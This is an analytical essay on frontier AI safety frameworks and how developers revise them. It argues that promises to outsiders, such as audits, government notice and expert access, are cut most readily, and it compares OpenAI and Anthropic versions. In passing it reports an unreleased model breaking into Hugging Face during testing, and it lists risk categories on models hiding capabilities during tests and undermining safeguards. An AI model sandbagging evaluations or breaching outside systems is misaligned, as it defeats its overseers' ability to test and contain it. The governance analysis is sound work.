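# Why outward-facing AI safety commitments are the easiest for developers to cut

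## What safety frameworks promise to people outside the company

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out how it will judge and handle severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic (2023) put the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect that September, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

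Most of the twelve frameworks work similarly. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of skill at which a model could make some catastrophe noticeably more likely, and tests whether its models reach it. The developer promises that if a model does, stronger safeguards will be ready before the model is released, and in some frameworks before it is trained any further. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

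Besides setting out what they will do with their own models, developers use safety frameworks to promise outsiders that they will publish test results, tell a government when a model becomes dangerous, and ask independent experts for their views. Whether these promises are the easiest for developers to cut depends a good deal on what counts as a promise to outsiders and what counts as cutting one.

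### How a company revises its framework

A company can rewrite its own safety framework. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors decides after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects part of the board. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group and can act without it. At G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, the executive committee approves changes. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, comes closest to giving outsiders a role, because it can raise its threshold only with its board's approval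 and input from external safety and security advisers. None of the rules that METR collected gives anyone outside the company a vote, so the people to whom a company makes a promise have no formal way to defend it.

What they have is the company's own account of what changed, and such accounts take four forms.

- **A redline** is a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked. Anthropic offers one for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy.
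- **An itemised list** names the changes one by one. OpenAI appended a list of twelve to version 2, and the tenth item is a frank one: the company would "deprioritize safety drills".
- **A narrative** explains the thinking behind a revision in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2, is of this type, with its talk of "targeted improvements".
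- **No account** means that the company replaces the old file and leaves the comparison to readers. xAI, for instance, has said that it intends to publish updates to its framework, which is not the same as promising to explain them.

Only a redline shows every change to a policy, since lists and narratives depend on what the compiler thought worth mentioning. But a redline is least useful after a full rewrite, when readers most need to know what changed, because it marks nearly every line. Anthropic called version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, "a comprehensive rewrite". It lists no redline for that version and sends readers to a separate post for the reasoning.

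That leaves room for a silent change, which is a material change that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strongly the promise binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a breach; any other change is only a change of wording. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is material. For version 2.2, Anthropic amended one footnote and called the revision minor, but the amendment widened the group of insiders that its stricter security standard does not have to protect against. That change was material but not silent, because Anthropic described it on its website.

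The frameworks also keep changing. Anthropic's had reached version 3.3 by 26 May 2026. Two days later, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) alongside the existing Preparedness Framework to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union. The new framework commits OpenAI to publishing a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

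### The test for an outward-facing promise

A commitment in a safety framework is outward-facing if keeping it requires the company to give someone outside it information, notice, access or a say in decisions. Commitments that the company could keep in full without giving outsiders anything are inward-facing, even though every line of a published framework is, in a loose sense, a promise to the public.

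Outward-facing commitments come in three kinds. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, had a clear example of each, and METR reproduces the clauses.

| Kind | What Anthropic promised in version 2.2 | Who receives something |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | to "publicly release key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models" | anyone |
| Notification | to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's baseline safeguards | a government |
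| Consultation | to "solicit input from external experts in relevant domains" when assessing capabilities and safeguards | the experts, who get access and a say |

A company can, by contrast, protect its model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, without telling anyone. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and eleven of METR's twelve frameworks include measures against theft. The company can restrict access to the weights, monitor its staff and harden its servers. It would want to do much of this anyway, because the weights are also its most valuable trade secret.

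A commitment is outward-facing if the company must give something to people outside it to keep its word, regardless of who benefits. Securing model weights protects the public, but it is not outward-facing because the company can do it without giving outsiders anything. Publishing a safety report is outward-facing, even though a well-received report can also help the company sell its model.

The headings in the frameworks don't show whether a commitment is made to people outside the company. Under "Transparency", Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to share report summaries with its own employees. METR found provisions on "accountability" in all twelve frameworks, but the passages it quotes from Naver and Nvidia deal only with bodies and staff inside those companies, so the twelve can't be taken as a count of promises to outsiders.

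Promises to inform the authorities also differ in how binding they are. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 that it "will" notify the US government. Google DeepMind wrote that it "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. xAI wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement of an imminent threat if it decides this is warranted. A company could hardly break a promise worded like xAI's, and would lose little by deleting it.

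An audit whose result stays inside the company is harder to classify. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, but it did not promise to publish the findings. The audit still counts as a promise to outsiders because it lets one outside reviewer, hired by the company, see records that would otherwise stay private. It makes most sense to treat it as a consultation promise with no disclosure promise attached. If a company kept commissioning audits but stopped publishing the results, it would be cutting disclosure while keeping consultation. Dropping an audit whose results had never been published would also be a cut, but outsiders would have a hard time noticing it.

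### Where the promises came from

Much of this language is older than the frameworks. In July 2023 several AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Three of its eight clauses cover outside involvement, information-sharing and publication. The companies promised to test major new models for dangerous behaviour, "drawing on independent domain experts". They also promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", including the safety tests they had run.

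The commitments also had important limits. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The reports could leave out test results that would be irresponsible to publish, which is the usual exception for information hazards (risks of harm from spreading true information). The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A developer that now gives a new law as its reason for dropping a promise can cite that wording if the law does cover substantially the same issues.

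OpenAI, at least, explicitly described its beta framework as a further way of meeting the July 2023 commitments. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a progress report OpenAI released before the Paris summit of February 2025, gives examples of what the company did to meet them. It lists OpenAI's system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model to report safety tests and safeguards, and names outside testers, including METR. It also cites OpenAI's August 2024 government testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, under which the institute and its British counterpart had tested two OpenAI models.

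The second source is the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more had joined by December 2025. Only a few companies had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, but every signatory agreed to publish one by the Paris summit. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, still listed six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

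The Seoul signatories agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their other commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share more detailed information that they cannot publish "with trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". The clause lets the companies decide which information is too sensitive to publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, starts from this clause and asks which facts companies should make public before training begins and which they should share only with trusted actors.

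The signatories made only limited commitments to involve outsiders. They agreed to set their risk thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including governments "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company that consults nobody can meet this last commitment by saying so.

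In May 2024, the Seoul signatories also agreed to explain publicly any change to their approach and give reasons for it. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now contain similar duties. Changing a framework silently is therefore hard to reconcile with a promise the company has already made, whatever the merits of the change.

### What "easiest to cut" could mean

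A company can cut a promise by removing, weakening or relocating it. A removed promise appears in no current document. A weakened promise remains but requires less, as when "will" becomes "may" or a duty that covered every major model now covers only some. A relocated promise moves from the framework to a companion document or a list of recommendations. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI relocated a whole category of risk, persuasion, which it now handles through its usage policies, its investigations of misuse and its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave.

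Relocation is hard to judge because its effect depends on where the promise goes. A promise moved into recommendations for the industry no longer binds the company that wrote it, while one moved into a document with legal force may bind the company more tightly than before. So a reader who finds a promise missing from the Preparedness Framework has to check the Frontier Governance Framework before concluding that the company dropped it.

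"Easiest" is also ambiguous. It can mean that developers cut these promises most often. Showing that requires comparing successive versions of a framework and calculating what share of each kind of promise was cut. For example, a framework that lost five of its thirty inward-facing promises and two of its four outward-facing ones would have lost a sixth of its inward-facing promises but half of its outward-facing ones.

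"Easiest to cut" can also mean that cutting these commitments causes the least resistance from staff or trouble with customers, regulators and the press. Staff resistance depends on whether a promise has an internal constituency, meaning staff whose work, budget or authority depends on it and who would fight to keep it. The phrase can also mean that the cuts attract the least notice, so that outsiders find out late or not at all.

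Evidence for one of these meanings is not evidence for the others. A promise may be very easy to drop and yet remain through every revision because it is just as easy to keep. Developers may repeatedly cut another kind of promise from public numbered lists and accept the criticism each time.

The main claim is that outward-facing promises are the easiest to cut because few people inside the company need them, they are burdensome to keep, and their loss is hard to see. One rival view is that laws and government testing agreements had made the promises redundant, so outsiders lost little when companies removed them. Another is that the pattern is the reverse, and developers have cut burdensome limits on their own conduct while adding disclosure.

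## What developers promised outsiders and what later versions say

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and found that seven developers had issued more than one. Anthropic had nine versions, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver two each. The other five had issued only one version, so they had no later version from which a promise could have been cut. These counts miss some edits, because Zhu also found that developers had changed the text of nine files but kept the same web address or version label. Two readers could therefore hold different documents with the same name.

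OpenAI's record is the easiest to check. Its two versions are sixteen months apart, and the second comes with a numbered list of changes.

### The audits OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, has a short list of promises headed "Accountability", and the first is about audits. OpenAI planned to keep a scorecard rating its models' risk from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity and persuasion, before and after it added safeguards. It promised that both the scorecard evaluations and the corresponding safeguards would be "audited by qualified, independent third-parties to ensure accurate reporting of results". The auditors would either reproduce OpenAI's findings or check its methods.

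The promise was weak in places from the start. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group would set the timetable, and the company's leadership had the final say. OpenAI promised to make the audit trail visible to the board and inside the company, but not to publish what the auditors found. Still, the wording committed OpenAI to audits, even though it left their timing open. The document ends with two worked examples, one about a highly persuasive model and one about a model forecast to reach the critical level in cybersecurity. In both, a third-party audit confirms that the safeguards are good enough before the company goes ahead, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

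Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, has no equivalent promise. Under its closest clause, the Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence put before it. Besides replacing "will" with "may", this changes the outsider's role from an auditor who checks whether the company has reported its own tests accurately to an adviser who gives a view on whatever evidence the company supplies. OpenAI adds that these advisers may not be AI experts. That is reasonable for judging how dangerous a piece of biological advice would be, but a biologist is not the obvious person to reproduce an AI company's test results.

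In version 2, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings and made two new documents, the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, the main basis for its decisions. It also abandoned the beta's method of judging safeguards, which was to rerun the capability tests on the safeguarded model, and called that method flawed. These changes may explain why the audit promise lapsed along with the scorecard, but OpenAI could have promised audits of the new reports instead, since a Capabilities Report can be inaccurate in the same ways as a scorecard.

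### Access for researchers and governments

The second promise on the beta's list was to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". The purpose was deeper testing, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI set no conditions on this promise, and the word "continue" implies the company was already doing this.

In version 2, OpenAI replaced it with two conditional clauses. The first covers tests of what a model can do. If OpenAI deems that a deployment "warrants deeper testing", it will work with third parties to evaluate the model independently "when available and feasible". The second covers attempts to break a model's safeguards, and applies if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants such tests and high-quality outside testing is available. OpenAI says it may seek this testing particularly for models above its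 High threshold, the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

So the trigger changed from the release of a model, which is public, to the company's private judgement. Outsiders could tell whether OpenAI had given researchers access to a released model, but they can't tell whether it should have deemed that a deployment warranted deeper testing. The caveat about finding suitable testers, which had appeared only in the beta's worked examples, also became part of the promise.

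The clause also no longer mentions governments, so the framework no longer commits OpenAI to giving them access. A state testing institute can still be one of the third parties, and OpenAI already had a testing agreement with the US institute when it published version 2. Elsewhere, version 2 treats the US government as an adviser, which is useful but doesn't give officials access to a model. OpenAI takes the government's feedback "where appropriate" when choosing which risks to track, and plans to consult it about models that could help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

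Version 2 lists more types of outside involvement than the beta did. Under Zhu's rule, a commitment that becomes stronger in some ways and weaker in others counts as weakened, with a flag to show that the change was mixed. That seems right here, because the added detail describes tests that OpenAI has no obligation to arrange unless it decides they are warranted.

Neither the accountability list in OpenAI's beta nor the matching section of version 2 includes a promise to tell a government when a model crosses a danger threshold, so OpenAI had no such promise to cut.

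### What OpenAI added

By contrast, OpenAI promised more disclosure in version 2 than in the beta. In the beta, it made no promise to publish its scorecard or test results, and mentioned system cards only as an existing safety process. In version 2, OpenAI wrote: "We will release information about our Preparedness Framework results". This promise applies to major deployments and covers the scope of testing, the capability evaluations in each tracked category, the reasoning behind the decision to deploy, and any other decisive information about the model. For a model beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe its safeguards.

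The company may redact or summarise all of this "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Zhu treats a list introduced by "including" as defining what a promise covers, so dropping a listed item would be a material change, but treats a list introduced by "for example" as only illustrative. On this approach, OpenAI has to cover each topic it lists, but its grounds for redaction aren't limited to intellectual property and safety, because "such as" introduces them only as examples.

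The new promise probably required little extra work from OpenAI, because the company was already doing what it promised. In the post announcing version 2, OpenAI named six releases for which it had published such findings, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, and said it would continue "with each frontier model release". That commitment is broader than the framework's, which covers "major deployments". OpenAI could break the commitment in the post without violating the framework if it released a frontier model without any findings and argued that the deployment was not a major one.

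A second addition came with a loosening of the company's own limits. Under version 2, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment", keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Requiring disclosure when an inward-facing commitment is relaxed fits the rival view that developers loosen burdensome limits on their own conduct while adding disclosure, though OpenAI also wrote firm conditions into the clause.

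OpenAI also promised to share summaries of its findings on a new group of risks, called Research Categories, "with the public where feasible". These include a model's ability to hide its capabilities during tests and to undermine its safeguards.

### What the list of changes left out

The beta's accountability list consisted of audits, outside access and safety drills. The drills were rehearsals for a fast-moving emergency, recommended at least once a year. They were the only one of the three promises that OpenAI could keep without involving outsiders, and the only one whose demotion it announced. OpenAI explained that it was turning to continuous red-teaming and assessment of its safeguards.

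None of the twelve items in the changelog mentions the audits or the access promise. The twelfth, on clarifying governance, describes how the Safety Advisory Group reviews launches and advises the leadership. Outside experts come up only as collaborators on research into new threats and as people OpenAI may consult during its more thorough tests. OpenAI introduced the list with the words "Key changes include", so it didn't claim the list was complete.

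Both changes appear to be silent by Zhu's test, because the changelog doesn't identify them even as part of a broader class. This isn't unusual. Zhu classifies 64% of changes across the corpus as silent, using a stricter standard that also counts changes an account mentions only vaguely.

The changelog also omits a change that reflects well on OpenAI, the new promise to publish results, so the company may not have been trying to hide bad news. Whoever compiled the list seems to have skipped the whole section on transparency and outside participation.

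Zhu draws on the study of organisations for two possible explanations of this sort of omission. One is structural secrecy, in which people in a specialised organisation record the changes they meant to make and miss the rest, so the gaps are uneven but don't favour the company. The other is decoupling, in which an organisation keeps its public image separate from what it does. If that were happening, unfavourable changes would be harder to spot than favourable ones. OpenAI's list looks more like structural secrecy to me, though one revision by one company is too small a sample to be sure.

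If that reading is right, the people who compiled the list did not consider outside participation a key part of the framework. This is some evidence that few insiders need such promises, though it doesn't show how burdensome the promises were to keep.

### OpenAI's documents since version 2

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 does not include the audit promise. The audits it describes cover information security, such as certification against the ISO 27001 standard, and not the accuracy of OpenAI's reports on dangerous capabilities. On consultation, the framework says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains". Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework at least used "will" for cases where OpenAI had decided a test was warranted, whereas the newer clause never makes outside input mandatory.

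By mid-2026, OpenAI had firmer wording on disclosure and notification than in 2023, but weaker wording on letting outsiders check its work. The company says it documents its risk assessment for each covered model in a report, publishes details in system cards or similar documents at launch, and decides at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It also says it will inform the authorities by the legal deadline if it determines that the law requires it to report a safety incident.

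The Preparedness Framework may soon change again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI considered the framework a poor fit for its current systems and dated most of it to December 2023. However, the company had rewritten the promises to outsiders in April 2025. Two events prompted the new rewrite: OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Before finishing the rewrite, OpenAI also adopted an inward-facing measure, making a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs even though it required roughly 20% more computing.

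In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and the post still linked to the version 2 announcement as the company's Preparedness Framework. No replacement appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new practices, including training frontier models without live internet access and preparing safety cases (structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable), both of which OpenAI could do without giving outsiders anything.

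### Anthropic's rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained all three kinds of outward-facing promise, with version 3.0. Anthropic kept a form of disclosure by introducing Risk Reports, its periodic published assessments of the overall risk of its models. It is unconfirmed whether version 3.0 kept the promise to notify the US government.

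Zhu counts a redline for version 3.0 too, although Anthropic's website lists none. There is good evidence that redlines help with smaller revisions. Zhu traced all 61 commitments from version 3.0 to version 3.1 and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. When Zhu relied only on Anthropic's written summaries, two of the five changes counted as silent under the strict standard. One of those still counted as silent under the lenient standard, which includes only changes that the account doesn't identify at all.

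Anthropic's companion document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, has an itemised changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the three earlier texts are no longer on the portal that hosted them. Zhu points out that readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot verify it. If Anthropic moved a promise from the main policy into this document and later softened it, outsiders would have to rely on the company's description of the change.

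### Revisions at xAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

xAI published no account of any kind for its four revisions. Zhu gives changes of this type their own code, separate from silent changes, because there is no account to check them against. The distinction is sensible for measurement, but it means that a developer can avoid a bad score for silence by explaining nothing at all.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They also examined revisions, including those by xAI and Google DeepMind, and concluded that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. They add that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible change from a weakened commitment unless developers publish a changelog with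 reasons. Their conclusion covers all kinds of commitments, so it does not show that promises to outsiders weakened more than others.

The scores help explain why some developers have few visible cuts. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development. A promise worded that way can hardly be weakened. Google DeepMind only aims to inform the authorities, so it has less to withdraw than Anthropic had. Counting cuts therefore tends to penalise the companies that promised most.

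Meta, Microsoft and Naver have each revised their frameworks once, which is not yet enough to show a pattern of keeping or cutting promises.

The table sets out the main changes in wording. It includes OpenAI's safety drills, an inward-facing promise, for comparison.

| Promise | Old wording | New wording | Date of change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: independent audits | Evaluations "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties" | Advisory group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" | April 2025 | None in the changelog |
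| OpenAI: outside access | "continue to enable external research and government access" | Third-party evaluation "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing" | April 2025 | None in the changelog |
| OpenAI: publishing results | No promise in the beta | "We will release information about our Preparedness Framework results" | April 2025 | To help the public understand what frontier AI can do |
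| OpenAI: safety drills | Drills at a "recommended minimum yearly basis" | "Deprioritize safety drills" (changelog) | April 2025 | A shift to continuous red-teaming and assessment of safeguards |
| OpenAI: expert input, in the companion framework | No earlier version | "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | May 2026 | The framework explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties |
| Anthropic: notice to government | "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" | Unconfirmed | February 2026 | Unconfirmed |

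## The case that outward-facing promises are the cheapest to drop

A company that wants to shorten its safety framework has to consider who will object to a cut and how the company will benefit. Promises to outsiders are arguably the easiest to drop because few people inside the company depend on them, and keeping them can expose the company to lawsuits, inform its rivals and help people who want to misuse its models.

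### Who inside the company would object

Anthropic wrote in its post on version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy that it had wanted the original policy to act as "an internal forcing function". The company hoped that requiring certain safeguards before it could train or launch a model would show its large and growing staff that those safeguards mattered. Anthropic thinks this part of the plan worked. It built increasingly accurate classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, to meet its ASL-3 standard. That standard is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using Anthropic's models to make chemical or biological weapons.

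Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the work on version 3.0, has described how many people this took. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided requests for exemptions, and made sure partner companies selling access to the models ran the same checks. The Responsible Scaling Officer kept track of decisions across departments. The policy's security standard also led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how much data could leave its systems at once.

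People whose work depends on a requirement have a reason to notice when someone proposes removing it. A promise to tell the US government about a dangerous model gives far fewer people such a reason. Someone in the policy or legal department has to write to the right official, perhaps once or twice a year, which doesn't require a team. The officials who would receive the notice may not know that the promise is being revised.

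A promise to consult outsiders creates work for a company's staff, who have to prepare access to the model, answer the testers' questions and respond to what they find. But most of those staff have other jobs to return to if the testing stops, and some may be relieved, particularly in the last weeks before a launch.

OpenAI's promise of independent audits may never have had anyone to defend it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, claims that OpenAI ignored the promise, and calls the discretionary wording that replaced it "weaker but more honest". If that is right, no one lost a project when OpenAI deleted the promise. But the review claims that OpenAI also ignored an inward-facing promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse.

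Former employees have also described how hard it is to get information out of AI companies. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public did not, and had only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They asked for the freedom to raise concerns publicly, which suggests they didn't expect to persuade the companies from inside to disclose more. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, said he left that October partly because of limits on what he could publish.

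Even a promise with support inside the company can fail, though. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. This inward-facing promise had a prominent team behind it, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team that month. Leike couldn't save the promise, but he made the problem public, whereas nobody seems to have resigned publicly over the missing audits.

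A demanding inward-facing promise can also face opposition inside the company. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause that badly damaged the business. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay Gallagher wrote from the perspective of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, quotes Karnofsky on the "enormous amount of pressure" this created to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but he did conclude that the promise was distorting the company's work. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and Anthropic published it a year later. It is hard to imagine that removing a notification clause would take such a long internal campaign.

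### What happened in other industries

Sociologists have long studied organisations that make commitments mainly because outsiders expect them. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal rules and structures partly to appear legitimate, even when following them closely would interfere with the work. Organisations avoid this conflict by letting daily work differ from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and by discouraging inspection that would reveal the gap.

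Decoupling would explain why nobody at a company feels responsible for a promise made to satisfy a government or a summit. But it explains why companies neglect such promises better than why they delete them. If a promise is no burden because nobody acts on it, the company may as well leave it in the document and get credit for it. Deleting it becomes attractive once somebody starts holding the company to it.

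In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association adopted after the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India. Members had to commit to codes of good practice, but during the period studied they faced no outside verification and no explicit penalty for falling short. King and Lenox found that members did not improve their environmental performance any faster than other chemical companies, and some of the estimates suggested that members improved more slowly.

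Many of the promises Responsible Care members made were inward-facing, since they concerned the companies' own pollution and plant safety. The study is therefore evidence that companies neglect promises that carry no sanctions, whoever the promises are made to. It also depended on outward disclosure. King and Lenox could measure the gap only because federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions.

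Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found a more encouraging case in corporate privacy. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed chief privacy officers and others working on privacy in five countries. Although American privacy statutes were patchy, privacy officers at leading American companies had gained real influence over product design. Two outside pressures helped them. The Federal Trade Commission had begun to treat unfair or misleading handling of personal data as a violation of consumer-protection law, and state laws required companies to tell people when their data had been stolen. Privacy officers could cite the latest embarrassing breach notice when they asked for money or a say in a product.

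So a duty to inform outsiders can create its own defenders inside an organization if breaking it has consequences. Notification promises at AI companies may lack such defenders because enforcement is weak, rather than because promises to outsiders always lack them.

### Staff who want to publish

The obvious objection is that many people at AI companies want to publish. Researchers want credit for their work, and policy staff want governments to trust the company. Lawyers may want a record showing that the company took care. Recruiters can use a good safety report because some candidates care about safety.

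Anthropic's experience supports the objection. The company published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found that writing it helped it understand the risks. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, has said that staff considering a change to the safeguards would often point out that they'd have to explain it in the next update. In version 3.0, Anthropic built on this pressure from publication by promising regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals. It says it will openly grade its progress against these goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", so the pressure to meet them comes mainly from having to report on them in public.

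Staff who want to publish don't necessarily want the company to be obliged to. A researcher needs permission to release a particular paper, and a policy team needs something good to show officials. Both can get what they want if the company decides case by case. The obligation matters most when the results are embarrassing or the launch is late, and staff who usually favour publication may then have mixed feelings. Lawyers in particular can value a record showing that the company took care and still advise against promising to publish it.

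This reply works better for some promises than for others. At Anthropic, the people who wanted Risk Reports persuaded the company to write a schedule of every three to six months into its policy. OpenAI added its promise to publish test results in the same revision in which it dropped the audits. Disclosure clearly has defenders, but notification and audits have fewer, because a private letter to an official or an unpublished audit earns a researcher no credit and gives a recruiter nothing to show candidates.

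California now gives some employees a legal way to defend a safety framework. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law, they may tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and the employer may not retaliate. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, these employees can report a broken promise, but they have much less to report if the company removes the promise first. Lawmakers also narrowed the protection by amending the bill to exclude contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis.

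### How a promise becomes a legal risk

American law doesn't generally require AI companies to make safety promises, but a company that makes promises it doesn't mean may be deceiving people. The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. A company that sells shares must also avoid misleading investors. This may soon matter to Anthropic, which has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

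The Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the software company SolarWinds suggests which public statements are legally risky. The commission sued in 2023, after hackers used SolarWinds software to break into customers' systems, partly over a statement on the company's website about its security practices. In July 2024 a federal judge let the fraud claims about that statement proceed but dismissed claims about vaguer assurances in blog posts and press releases as puffery, or talk too general for an investor to rely on. The commission dropped the case in November 2025. A lawyer advising an AI company could reasonably conclude from the ruling that specific commitments are dangerous and vague ones are fairly safe.

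SB 53 strengthens the incentive because it ties penalties to what a large developer chooses to put in its framework.

| Section | What the law says | What it means for a voluntary promise |
|---|---|---|
| 22757.12(a) | A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework | A promise placed in that framework becomes enforceable |
| 22757.12(b)(2) | It must publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days | The developer may delete a promise but has to give a reason |
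| 22757.12(e) | It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, except in good faith and reasonably | Claiming to keep a promise is risky if the company isn't keeping it |
| 22757.15 | Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue | Outsiders who lose out cannot enforce the promise themselves |

The codified text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) has the same $1 million ceiling. According to the California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the ceiling at $10 million, and the good-faith exception was added late.

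The law requires a framework to cover certain topics, including how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but mostly lets the developer decide what to promise about each. Every promise beyond the minimum therefore adds something the attorney general could enforce. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained about how little the law requires, telling Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed".

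A developer can limit the risk by keeping ambitious promises out of the document that has legal force. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Gallagher argues that it is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers, which leaves Anthropic's detailed promises in a voluntary document and only vague ones in the enforceable one. Splitting the documents doesn't remove all the risk, because the ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk also covers statements outside its compliance framework.

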